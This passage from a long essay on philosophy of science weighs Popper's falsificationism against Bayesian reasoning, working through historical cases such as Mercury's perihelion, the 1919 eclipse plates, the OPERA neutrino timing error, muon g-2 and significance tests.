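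The searches then made $A$ more probable, leaving aside Mercury's motion. The table applies Dorling's formula twice, first assuming that every rival to Newton's law would have produced the anomaly, and then that only a tenth of them, weighted by probability, would have.

| Probability of $A$, apart from the anomaly | $T$ if all rivals explain the anomaly | $T$ if a tenth do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
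| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The last row is too severe for 1900, because Seeliger had not yet proposed his dust explanation, which some astronomers took seriously. Something between the second and third rows seems fair. On these numbers, an astronomer in 1900 should have been nearly sure that Vulcan did not exist. She should have been less sure than Le Verrier had been that Newton's law was exact, but she could still reasonably have thought the law more likely right than wrong.

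She also had one definite rival to consider. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that gravity would account for Mercury's motion if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Simon Newcomb, who had helped to establish the figure of 43 arcseconds, took up the idea the following year. Popper's rule allows this change, which implied that the Moon's orbit should turn by an extra 1.4 arcseconds a year. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out in 1903. Lakatos would have to say that Hall had changed the hard core and left Newton's programme. Smid could call the change ad hoc, because nobody knew why the exponent should have that value. The Ockham factor alone would penalize Hall's exponent no more than Vulcan, since each has one number fitted to Mercury, so a Bayesian who found the exponent less believable would have to give it a lower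 prior.

Hall's exponent also indicates that little was at stake for most purposes. If Newton's law was wrong in this way, its exponent was off by less than one part in ten million, and an astronomer could still use the law to predict eclipses. Her confidence that it was a superb approximation should not have changed. How far to lower her confidence that it was exact depended on which column of the table she believed. To choose one, she needed to know how many of the theories that nobody had yet written down would move Mercury's perihelion by 43 arcseconds without affecting the Moon's motion.

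## When the measurement or the calculation may be wrong

By 1900 hardly anyone doubted that Mercury's perihelion moved faster than Newton's theory predicted. In other cases, scientists are unsure whether a prediction has failed. An instrument may have given a wrong reading, or someone may have miscalculated what the theory predicts.

### Evidence that is only probable

The chemist who gave her theory a prior of 0.7 was certain that her cooled sample was not magnetic. Suppose instead that the needle on her meter trembled, and she is only 80 percent sure. She has already worked out what to believe in either case: 0.16 if the sample was not magnetic and 0.85 if it was. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) that someone in her position should average the two answers, weighting each by how probable she now thinks it is. If $q$ is her new probability that the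 failure was real, *Jeffrey's rule* gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(T) = q\,P(T \mid F) + (1-q)\,P(T \mid S) = 0.8 \times 0.163 + 0.2 \times 0.847 \approx 0.30$$

Her belief falls to 0.30, not 0.16. If she were 95 percent sure, it would fall to 0.20.

The rule assumes that the trembling needle affects the probability of her theory only by changing the probability that the sample was magnetic. Her original calculation already allowed a 5 percent chance that an impure sample or a bad thermometer would stop the sample becoming magnetic even if her theory was true. The rule deals with a separate doubt, that the sample might have been magnetic without her noticing.

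The chemist could easily put the wrong number into the rule. Suppose she knows that her meter is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the sample is magnetic, and it reads non-magnetic. Before the reading, she gave the sample a probability of 0.785 of being magnetic, so Bayes' theorem makes her only 52 percent sure that it was not, rather than 80 percent. Her belief in the theory falls to 0.49. To become 80 percent sure, she would need a reading about 15 times as likely from a non-magnetic sample as from a magnetic one.

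Jeffrey's rule also makes refutation less absolute when the evidence is uncertain. If the theory had completely ruled out a non-magnetic sample, a failure known with certainty would have reduced its probability to zero. A failure that is 80 percent sure reduces it to 0.17, and a later test can raise it again. Reichenbach wanted doubt about the evidence to carry over into doubt about the refutation, and Jeffrey's rule allows this.

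Popper would have told the chemist to cool the sample again. Her report is a basic statement, which anyone can retest, and he thought her feeling of being 80 percent sure was irrelevant to the argument. This is good advice if another test is cheap. Jeffrey's rule cannot replace a retest, because she has to supply $q$ herself and can't use the rule to check whether 80 percent is reasonable. But she may have to make decisions before she can repeat the test, including whether repeating it is worth the money, and for those she needs some idea of how doubtful the report is.

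### Two experiments that disagreed

Doubt about a measurement can also come from another measurement. Dorling's example is a pair of experiments on quantum theory from the early 1970s. In 1964 the physicist John Bell had compared quantum theory with *local hidden-variable theories*. In these theories, each particle carries properties that fix how it will respond to a measurement, and measuring one particle cannot affect a distant one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* explains that, given certain auxiliary conditions, no theory that is local in Bell's sense can reproduce all the probabilities of quantum theory.

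Experimenters can test local theories against quantum theory by sending pairs of photons towards two polarizing filters and recording how often both photons get through. They calculate a number called $S$ from the results at four combinations of filter angles. Local theories imply that $S$ is at most 2, while quantum theory allows it to reach 2.83 with ideal equipment.

Richard Holt's experiment at Harvard favoured the local theories, and John Clauser's at Berkeley favoured quantum theory. Dorling reconstructs how the two men might have changed their minds. He assumes that both slightly preferred the local theories at first and trusted Holt's apparatus more than Clauser's. He chose his starting numbers "to make the situation as paradoxical as possible", though he suspected they were close to the truth.

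| Probability that | At the start | After Holt's result | After Clauser's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantum theory is right | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Holt's apparatus was adequate | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Clauser's apparatus was adequate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

(Dorling gives "about 7%" for Holt's apparatus at the end, but his own inputs lead to 8.6 percent.)

Holt did not find the correlations that quantum theory predicts. He was certain not to find them if the local theories are right, but if quantum theory is right, he would have missed them only with an inadequate apparatus. The prior probability that his apparatus was inadequate was 0.2, so the odds on quantum theory fall to a fifth of what they were. Holt's trust in his apparatus also falls, even though it gave the result he expected, because an inadequate apparatus was certain to give that result and an adequate one would give it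 only if the local theories were right.

Clauser did find the correlations. Dorling assumes that they would certainly appear if quantum theory is right and the apparatus works, and otherwise have a 1 percent chance of appearing by accident. Clauser's result then has a likelihood of 0.505 under quantum theory and 0.01 under the local theories, which multiplies the odds on quantum theory by 50.5. His result outweighs Holt's, even though his apparatus is less trusted, because a poor apparatus can easily hide a correlation but can seldom create one.

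The conclusion depends heavily on that 1 percent. If some fault in Clauser's apparatus had a 10 percent chance of producing the correlations, the final probability of quantum theory would be 0.47 instead of 0.89. Dorling's figure covers chance fluctuations, which Clauser could reduce by collecting more data, but the probability of a persistent fault is harder to estimate.

The history also differed from Dorling's version. According to *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020), Clauser and Stuart Freedman reported their result in 1972, using photons from calcium, with $S$ equivalent to 2.388 ± 0.072. Holt and his supervisor Francis Pipkin, using photons from mercury, got the equivalent of 1.728 ± 0.104 around the same time. They circulated a preprint but never formally published it, because they suspected they had made an error. The order of the two results does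 not change the final probabilities in Dorling's calculation. With Clauser's result first, the probability of quantum theory would rise from 0.45 to 0.98 and then fall to 0.89.

Dorling also writes, mistakenly, that Clauser got Holt's result when he used Holt's apparatus. Clauser repeated the mercury experiment three years later and got 2.308 ± 0.074, well above the limit for local theories. He found that the correlations were very sensitive to stresses in the lenses and in the glass bulb that held the mercury. Holt and Pipkin had noticed stresses in their bulb too, but had not repeated their measurements. Clauser's repeat was much better evidence against Holt's result than the calcium experiment had been, because it used the same kind of light source and revealed a likely cause of that result.

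### The eclipse photographs of 1919

General relativity predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers called the rival prediction Newtonian. It assumed that gravity pulls on light but that space is not curved, and it gave half as much bending, 0.87 arcseconds. Two British expeditions photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919, one from Sobral in Brazil and the other from the island of Principe, off West Africa. The Sobral expedition used two telescopes, one with a 4-inch lens and one with a larger "astrographic" lens, designed to photograph a wide area of sky. The Principe expedition used one telescope, also astrographic.

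| Telescope | Deflection found in 1919 | Measured again in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 or 1.52 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

Dorling considers only the two telescopes at Sobral. The result from the astrographic telescope matched Newton's prediction and the result from the other matched Einstein's, so at least one was wrong. The Sun's heat could have distorted the large mirror that fed light to the astrographic telescope, shifting the star images from Einstein's positions to Newton's. Nobody could think of a fault that would have shifted the images in the other telescope the opposite way. The pair of results was therefore much more likely if Einstein was right. For example, if a fault that shifted the images towards Newton's positions had a probability of 0.1, and one that shifted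 them towards Einstein's had a probability of 0.005, the odds on Einstein's theory against Newton's would rise by a factor of 20.

This reasoning is sound, but Dorling adds that astronomers had no direct evidence at the time that the mirror had distorted. The official report by Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, published in 1920, contains such evidence. It reproduces a note the observers wrote at 3 a.m. on 30 May, after they had developed the first four plates and found "a serious change of focus". They blamed uneven heating of the mirror and added, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." They therefore distrusted the plates before anyone knew which theory the measurements would favour.

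The heat might have only blurred the images, or it might have changed the telescope's magnification. A change in magnification moves star images outwards and can look like the bending of light. Bending shifts the images closest to the Sun most, while magnification shifts the images farthest from the centre most. The two effects were hard to separate because the images were blurred and the team measured them in only one direction. The team got 0.93 by estimating the change in magnification from the same poor plates. If they instead assumed that the heat had only blurred the images, they got 1.52. The plates therefore supported Newton only if the magnification had changed, and such a change would itself be a reason to distrust them.

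In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that Arthur Eddington's enthusiasm for relativity had biased the treatment of the data. But Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, found no sign in the archives that Eddington helped analyse the Sobral plates. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, was in charge of that work and must have decided to set the astrographic plates aside. Dyson was sceptical about relativity and later wrote that the result was "contrary to my expectations". The story that Eddington blamed the mirror, which Mayo uses, therefore attributes the decision to the wrong person.

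*Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), Kennefick's longer account, quotes an exchange between Dyson and Eddington. In his draft, Dyson averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes and got 1.83, very close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected to the average, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth". He thought two results that plainly disagreed should not be combined just because their errors cancelled. His word "truth" shows how sure he was of Einstein, but his objection made the published evidence look less impressive.

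Earman and Glymour also thought the Sobral astrographic plates deserved about as much weight as those from Principe. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, trace this to a statistical mistake. Earman and Glymour took the scatter among the Sobral plates, 0.48 arcseconds, as the uncertainty of the plates' average, and compared it with Eddington's total uncertainty of about 0.45. But Eddington's figure, unlike theirs, included possible systematic errors, which affect every plate in the same way. The scatter alone at Principe was 0.22.

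Dorling's omission of Principe barely changes the strength of the evidence. Cloud left Eddington with two usable plates, and he had to take the magnification from photographs of another part of the sky. If we treat the uncertainty as a bell curve, his result favours Einstein over Newton by a factor of only about 4. The result is useful mainly because it came from a different telescope on a different continent, so the heat at Sobral could not have affected it.

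The 4-inch telescope provided most of the evidence. If the astronomers allowed for every fault in it, its result favours Einstein over Newton by about 80 million to 1. But suppose there was a 1 percent chance that they failed to allow for one, and that a faulty telescope could have given any result from 0 to 3 arcseconds. The factor then falls to about 300, or to 27 if the chance was 10 percent. The chance of such a fault therefore affects the strength of this evidence far more than the published uncertainty does.

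### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced a result that conflicted with special relativity. Its detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent through the Earth from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 km away. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the distance. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. The gap was about six standard deviations. If the stated uncertainties covered every source of error, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly once in a billion experiments.

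Most physicists nevertheless thought OPERA had made a mistake, both because they trusted relativity and because other evidence conflicted with the result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the same fraction as OPERA's neutrinos, they would have arrived about four years early. They had much less energy than OPERA's, so more energetic neutrinos might still have travelled faster than light. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos as energetic as OPERA's would have lost much of their energy on the way, and the detectors recorded no such loss.

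A Bayesian can represent this doubt with rough numbers. Suppose a physicist gives odds of one to a million that neutrinos can travel this fast, and thinks such a complicated timing experiment has a 1 percent chance of hiding an error that would produce the same result. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises the odds to no more than one to 10,000. The one-in-a-billion probability of a chance fluctuation hardly matters, because an overlooked error was so much more likely.

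Popper's rules also allowed physicists to wait for a reproducible effect, though not to dismiss OPERA's result without testing it. The collaboration repeated the measurement that autumn using much shorter neutrino pulses from CERN, because critics had wondered whether the original pulses, about 10 microseconds long, made the departure times too uncertain. Twenty neutrinos arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average. The shorter pulses removed that possible source of error, but the repeat measurement relied on the same clock.

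The neutrinos seemed early because an optical fibre that carried the time signal from a satellite receiver was not properly connected, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A second fault, in the oscillator of OPERA's clock, partly cancelled the first. The team confirmed the delay by comparing the arrival times of cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD. The comparison showed that OPERA's clock had shifted by about the same amount in 2008 and returned to normal at the end of 2011. This direct evidence about the clock didn't depend on any opinion about relativity.

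ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, reported in March 2012 that its neutrinos had arrived within a nanosecond of the time expected for light, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. In OPERA's corrected result, published that July, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

Popper's account describes well what the physicists did, since they tested the report until they found the fault. It is less able to explain why nearly all of them expected to find one, or why Einstein was confident that Dayton Miller was wrong about the ether. A Bayesian can explain the physicists' expectation, but only by assigning a prior probability to relativity and guessing how often careful experimenters overlook something.

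### The muon's magnetism

With OPERA, the prediction was clear and the measurement was wrong, but for the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the doubt was about the prediction. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and a number $g$, slightly more than 2, describes its strength. Physicists measure half the excess over 2, $a = (g-2)/2$, by sending muons around a magnetic ring and measuring how fast their magnetic direction turns. Every kind of particle that can interact with the muon contributes to $a$, so a gap between the measured value and the one calculated from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, could be a sign of unknown particles.

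The table gives $a$ in units of $10^{-11}$, with the combined result of all the experiments in the third column.

| | Calculated | Measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,059 ± 22 | 249 ± 48 |
| 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 116,592,072 ± 15 | 38 ± 64 |

In August 2023, the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab reported a measurement about five standard deviations from the value calculated in 2020, the level at which particle physicists usually claim a discovery. When Fermilab published its final result in June 2025, the gap was 0.6 standard deviations. It had shrunk mainly because an international group of theorists had published a new calculation in May, while the measured value had barely moved.

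Most of the difficulty came from one contribution, in which the muon interacts with short-lived particles made of quarks. Physicists can't calculate this with the methods they use for electromagnetism, because the force between quarks is too strong. For the 2020 value they worked it out from experiments that collided electrons with positrons. In 2021 the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal collaboration published a precise calculation using *lattice* methods, which simulate the quarks on a grid of points in space and time. This gave a larger contribution, which removed much of the gap. In 2023 the CMD-3 collision experiment in Novosibirsk also pointed to a larger contribution, in conflict with earlier collision experiments. The theorists could not reconcile the collision results, so they based their 2025 value on lattice calculations by several groups.

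The gap closed because the calculated value rose by 223. If the theorists had kept the 2020 value and only widened its uncertainty to 62, the calculation would still have differed from the final measurement by about four standard deviations.

Dorling thinks that, for predictions of this kind, the odds that a long and subtle calculation contains no error may be only about 9 to 1, even after the most careful checking. Suppose a physicist in 2023 gave the Standard Model and the 2020 calculation a probability of 0.9 each. By Dorling's formula for a crucial experiment, which assumes that every rival predicted the observed result, both would fall to 0.47. If the lattice result had already lowered her confidence in the calculation to 0.5, the Standard Model would fall only to 0.82 and the calculation to 0.09. These falls are probably too large, because the assumption about rivals is very unfavourable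 to the Standard Model. Most theories with new particles could have given a gap of almost any size.

In 2023 physicists had an excellent measurement but disagreed about what the Standard Model predicted, so they could not yet apply Popper's modus tollens. The opposite problem arose in 1853, when Adams corrected Laplace's calculation of the Moon's motion and showed that a prediction that had seemed to match observation did not.

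The new agreement supports the Standard Model less strongly than the small gap suggests. The calculated value is now about four times as uncertain as the measured one, so an unknown particle with a modest effect could go unnoticed. A successful lattice calculation also does not explain why the collision experiments gave conflicting results.

### Checking only the unwelcome results

Physicists searched OPERA's equipment for a fault because they disliked its result. If the loose fibre had instead cancelled another error and made the neutrinos arrive exactly on time, probably nobody would have looked for it. Checking unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones is a problem even if every fault that scientists find is real.

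Scientists might run 100 tests of a theory that, with accurate equipment, would show 40 successes and 60 failures. Faulty equipment reverses one result in ten, so 4 of the successes look like failures and 6 of the failures look like successes. Without checking, the scientists record 42 successes. If they check only the apparent failures and correct the mistakes, they recover the 4 lost successes but keep the 6 false ones, and record 46. Checking reduces the number of wrong results from 10 to 6, but moves the recorded success rate further from the true 40%.

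In 1915 Einstein and Wander de Haas tested whether magnetism comes from circulating electric charges by measuring how an iron cylinder twists when its magnetism changes. Their theory predicted a value of 1 for a certain ratio. They got 1.45 from one set of measurements and 1.02 from another, and de Haas later recalled that they attributed the 1.45 to experimental error because the 1.02 was so close to the predicted value. Other experimenters soon found a value near 2. Dorling cites this experiment as a case where a theory gained support despite being wrong by a factor of two, but he leaves out that Einstein and de Haas had reported agreement with the theory.

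If the equipment is equally reliable in both cases, a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one, so a Bayesian has reason to check it first rather than treat all results alike. But she then has to remember that the unchecked results are less secure than they look. If a physicist has found a fault in every experiment against a theory but has never looked for one in the experiments that support it, she has learned much less about the theory than it appears from her record.

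Independent repetition makes an undetected error less likely, because other scientists are unlikely to make the same mistake with different equipment. Changing the right part of the test matters more than repeating it many times. When OPERA repeated its measurement with shorter pulses, it could not have exposed a bad clock, but ICARUS could. In the tests of quantum theory during the 1970s, experimenters set their filters before the photons left the source, so repeating those tests could not rule out a signal passing between the two sides. In 1982 Alain Aspect and his colleagues redirected the photons between different filters every 10 nanoseconds, while each photon needed about 20 to reach its detector. Their switches followed a nearly regular pattern, which left a smaller loophole. *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* recounts how a team led by Gregor Weihs later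 used random settings at stations 400 metres apart and got an $S$ of 2.73 ± 0.02. Quantum theory passed this test too, and the result was much harder to attribute to a signal between the two sides.

Repeating a measurement helps less if the observers know what answer to expect. The physicist Dennis Sciama suspected in 1969 that the published eclipse results would have varied more if the observers had not known which value they were "supposed" to obtain. This is hard to prove from the results alone, since accurate results would also agree. Dyson still wanted to check the agreement found in 1919, so he sent another expedition to the eclipse of 1922. Clouds blocked its view, but a team from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the same eclipse from Australia and also found the deflection that Einstein had predicted. According to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, Dyson accepted only then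 that no hidden error had spoiled the 1919 results.

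## Testing a theory without a rival

In 1919 astronomers could compare Einstein's prediction with Newton's. Scientists often have only one theory, and a result that the theory makes improbable but doesn't rule out. Popper's modus tollens requires no second theory, but it can't refute a theory that the result doesn't contradict. To use Bayes' theorem instead, scientists need the probability of the result if the theory is false. A theory that predicts only probabilities is a problem for both accounts.

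### Hypotheses that no result can contradict

A fair penny has a one-half chance of landing heads on each toss, so it can land heads a hundred times running. The probability of this is about one in $10^{30}$, but in a long enough series of tosses such a run is almost certain to occur. Almost everyone would give up the hypothesis that a penny is fair after seeing a hundred heads in a row, but no finite number of tosses contradicts it. Popper saw this in section 65 of his book and wrote that it must look like "a fatal blow to my basic ideas on method". Physicists use probability hypotheses constantly, and by his criterion a hypothesis with no potential falsifiers is not scientific.

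He then shows what could happen if scientists used such hypotheses without restriction. Suppose particles move at random. There is a tiny chance that all those in some region will, for a while, move just as the law of gravity requires. If the world lasts long enough, this is almost bound to happen. Someone could therefore "explain" gravity, or any other regularity, as a temporary coincidence in a random world. Popper calls this speculative metaphysics, because nothing could count against it.

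Popper's remedy is a rule that scientists must never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. They may then treat a probability hypothesis as "practically falsified" if they find a reproducible deviation from it, but not on the basis of one freak result. If a physicist saw the molecules of a gas briefly withdraw into one part of their container, Popper would accept that this was possible. But he would say that she could not repeat it, and so could not find out whether she had made a mistake.

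The rule leaves open how improbable a deviation must be before scientists treat it as forbidden. Popper answers that the choice hardly matters when the numbers are enormous. Suppose a box holds $10^{20}$ molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. If we forbid the largest deviations, with a total probability of one in a thousand, the share in the left half must lie within $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ of one half. If we forbid only those with a total probability of one in a trillion, the limit widens to $3.6 \times 10^{-10}$, and no pressure gauge could detect the difference. But with 10,000 tosses of a penny, the first choice would allow up to about 5,165 heads and the second up to about 5,357. Popper had said that he could extend his answer to other cases "without much difficulty", but in a later note he admits that he doubts those words and says that such cases need very subtle statistical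 methods.

A low probability can't be the whole criterion either. In 10,000 tosses of a fair penny, the most probable result is exactly 5,000 heads, and even that has a probability of only 0.008. In the early 1970s Donald Gillies proposed a rule that deals with this, and Popper added a note to his book calling it a new solution. The rule requires the result to fall in a region that has a small total probability under the hypothesis, and every result in that region must be much less probable than the most probable result. Counts at least 200 away from 5,000 meet both conditions. Their total probability is about 0.00006, and 5,200 heads is about 3,000 times less probable than 5,000. Exactly 5,000 heads meets only the first condition.

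### Significance tests

Statisticians already had a procedure much like this, the *significance test*, which R. A. Fisher made popular in the 1920s. The researcher chooses a measure of how far a result departs from what the hypothesis leads her to expect. She then calculates the *p-value*, the probability of getting a departure at least as large as hers if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the penny lands heads 5,098 times in 10,000 tosses. The standard deviation is 50, so the count is 1.96 standard deviations from 5,000, and the p-value is 0.05. By a common convention, that is just low enough to reject the hypothesis that the penny is fair.

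The 0.05 is not the probability that the penny is fair. To calculate that, she would also need a prior and the probability of the result if the penny is biased. The 0.05 is also not the chance that she is wrong when she rejects the hypothesis. If she tests 1,000 pennies of which only 10 are biased, she will reject about 50 of the fair ones. Even if she also catches all 10 biased pennies, about 50 of her 60 rejections will be wrong. A p-value doesn't measure the size of the bias either, since 60 heads in 100 tosses gives nearly the same p-value as 5,098 in 10,000.

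Lee and Pawitan call p-values Popperian because statisticians deduce them from the hypothesis, but add that people often interpret them inductively, as evidence from observations. Fisher did not want scientists to rely on a single low p-value. In a passage quoted by Mayo, he says that we can demonstrate a phenomenon when we know how to conduct an experiment that will "rarely fail to give us a statistically significant result". This is very close to Popper's demand for a reproducible effect. Critics have complained since the 1950s that Popper ignored the theory of statistical testing, as Gelman and Shalizi (2011) note in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. The complaint applies more to Popper's 1934 book than to its English edition, which has an appendix on statistical tests.

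### One result, two verdicts

A Bayesian can reach the opposite conclusion from the same 5,098 heads. If the penny is fair, the probability of exactly 5,098 heads is about 0.0012. Suppose the alternative is that the penny has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally probable. Then every count from 0 to 10,000 is equally probable too, so 5,098 heads has a probability of about 0.0001. The Bayes factor is about 12 in favour of the hypothesis that the penny is fair, which the significance test rejected.

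Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley, who drew attention to it in 1957. The usual version concerns measurements. Suppose a theory implies that some quantity is exactly zero, and that single measurements of it scatter with a standard deviation of 1. If the theory is false, the quantity follows a bell curve around zero, also with a standard deviation of 1. A scientist takes $n$ measurements, and their average lies $z$ standard errors from zero. The formula that Costa applied to Neptune then gives a Bayes factor in favour of zero of

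$$\sqrt{1+n}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{1+n}\right)$$

The table keeps $z$ at 1.96, so that the p-value is always 0.05.

| Measurements | Average | p-value | Bayes factor in favour of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.05 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 0.05 | 147 |

The p-value depends only on how many standard errors separate the average from zero. The Bayes factor also depends on how well the alternative predicted the average. With 10,000 measurements, the alternative predicted it very badly, because most of its probability was on values much further from zero than 0.02. If the true value had been 0.5, which the alternative made quite likely, the average would have been about 50 standard errors from zero. An average of 0.0196 is surprising if the quantity is zero, but much more surprising if it could have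 been anything between −2 and 2.

Bayesians conclude that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence at best. Even a rival chosen after seeing the data to match the observed average exactly makes the data only $e^{1.96^2/2}$, or 6.8, times as probable as the hypothesis does. Someone who began with even odds should still give the hypothesis a probability of at least 0.13. Gelman and Shalizi, who defend a form of significance testing, agree that p-values can "drastically overstate the evidence" against a hypothesis.

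Defenders of significance tests reply that the factor of 15 depends too much on the prior. If the bell curve for the alternative had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the same 10,000 measurements would favour zero by 147 to 1. If it had a standard deviation of 0.02, they would favour the alternative by about 2 to 1. Yet whether the standard deviation is 1 or 10, someone who accepts the alternative will estimate the quantity at 0.0196, give or take 0.01. Gelman and Shalizi object to Bayes factors because an assumption that barely affects the conclusions within a model can greatly affect which model is favoured, and they think this is "a problem without a solution".

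Another reply is that the hypothesis was hardly credible to begin with, since no real penny has exactly a one-half chance of landing heads. That is true of pennies but less obvious in physics, where a theory may give good reasons for an exact zero. The objection about the width is also weaker when scientists have a physical reason for choosing it, as Jefferys and Berger did for Mercury. Without such a reason, the Bayes factor depends mostly on somebody's guess about the width.

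### Severe tests

Popper wanted theories to pass severe tests but gave no way to calculate severity. Mayo uses the error rates of statistical tests to calculate it. On her account, a claim passes a severe test when the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

Suppose a penny lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, exactly as expected if it is fair. A penny with a 55 percent chance of heads would also pass the significance test at least four times in five. So the hypothesis that the penny is fair has passed, but not severely, and the result does not justify concluding that there is no bias of that size. With 10,000 tosses, a penny with that bias would almost never pass.

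Mayo's later work with Aris Spanos uses the same idea to separate the claims that one result supports from those it doesn't. For 5,098 heads in 10,000 tosses, with each probability worked out for a penny exactly on the borderline:

| Claim about the chance of heads | Probability of a less favourable result if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| More than 0.500 | 0.975 |
| More than 0.505 | 0.83 |
| More than 0.510 | 0.48 |
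| Less than 0.520 | 0.98 |

By this standard, the result is good evidence that the penny favours heads, but poor evidence that it does so by more than one percentage point. This removes some of the puzzle about large samples, because rejecting fairness after 10,000 tosses doesn't entitle a researcher to claim a large bias. The Bayesian still denies that 5,098 heads is good evidence of any bias.

Judging whether a test is severe doesn't always require numbers. Mayo takes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, about small "dense bodies" that microscopes show in blood cells. Techniques based on quite different physical processes showed identical configurations of these bodies, which almost certainly would not have happened if the microscope had created them. The claim that the bodies are real has therefore passed a severe test. In another example, experiments on rats may give good grounds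 for thinking that saccharin causes cancer in rats. The claim that it causes cancer in humans has not passed a severe test until researchers have ruled out errors in going from rats to people and from high doses to low ones.

One Bayesian objection comes from Jeffreys, who complained that a p-value counts results more extreme than the actual one, so a scientist could reject a true hypothesis for failing to predict things that never happened. Severity also depends on results that did not occur. Most Bayesians accept the *likelihood principle*, under which only the probability of the actual result matters. Mayo agrees that her methods conflict with this principle, but she can reply that judging how good a test is requires asking what else it might have shown.

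Colin Howson raised a different objection, that severity leaves out how probable the claim was beforehand. An example in Elliott Sober's *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) illustrates this, although Sober uses it for another purpose. An imaginary tuberculosis test comes out positive for 997 in 1,000 people who have the disease and 2 in 1,000 who don't. If a man tests positive, the claim that he has tuberculosis has passed a severe test, since a healthy person would test negative with a probability of 0.998. But suppose only one person in 10,000 has the disease where he lives. In a population of a million, about 100 sick people and 2,000 healthy people would test positive, so his chance of being ill is about 5 percent.

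Salmon made a similar proposal, that the prior of a hypothesis should be the proportion of similar hypotheses that have succeeded. Mayo replies that even if 60 percent of them had, she does not see how knowing this would help, because she wants to know about *this* hypothesis. For Newman, that is a poor answer, because a doctor who ignored how rare the disease was would treat about twenty healthy people for every sick one. It is a much better answer for a theory of gravity, because nobody can say which population of theories it came from or what proportion of them are true.

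The phrase "if the claim were false" is also hard to apply, because the dense bodies might not be real for many different reasons, and the judgement that different techniques would almost certainly have disagreed has to cover all of them. Mayo deals with this by dividing an inquiry into small claims, each about one error, so that "false" means only that this error is present. As a result, large theories mostly go untested as wholes. Astronomers can severely test the claim that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds near the Sun, but this is not a severe test of everything in general relativity.

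### Rivals nobody has thought of

A Bayesian who wants a probability for a whole theory cannot divide the problem this way, because she needs a likelihood for the *catch-all*, which includes every rival nobody has yet thought of.

The imaginary astronomer of 1968 shows how much can depend on the probability of a result if the theory is false. Her belief in the solar theory fell from 0.5 to 0.25 because she gave Davis's low count a probability of 0.2 if the theory was true and 0.6 if it was false. If she had replaced the 0.6 with 0.2, her belief would have stayed at 0.5, and with 0.05 it would have *risen* to 0.8. Whether the result counted against the theory therefore depended on this second probability, which is an average over every other way the Sun might shine. Without knowing something about those rivals, she can be sure only that this probability is at most 1, which means her belief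 could not have fallen below about 0.17.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that we should take the unknown rivals seriously. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence they had supported those theories as well as their own. In 1900, for example, no astronomer considering alternatives to Newton's theory had thought of general relativity. If Stanford is right, the catch-all should often have a large share of the probability, even though its likelihood is the one we know least about.

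Salmon thought the likelihood of the catch-all was "utterly intractable", because to find it, as Mayo quotes him, "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". He proposed to compare two stated theories instead:

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid E)}{P(T_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T_1)}{P(E \mid T_2)}$$

The catch-all cancels out when Salmon compares two theories. If a theory does not entail the evidence, he adds auxiliary assumptions until it does. Both likelihoods are then 1, so the comparison depends entirely on which package of theory and assumptions was more plausible beforehand. Mayo objects that this makes the verdict even more dependent on priors than it is in the ordinary Bayesian calculation. John Earman asks how anyone could use such a comparison to make decisions. If one theory is 30 times as probable as another, their probabilities might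 be 0.9 and 0.03 or 0.003 and 0.0001, and someone who has to act on the better theory needs to know which.

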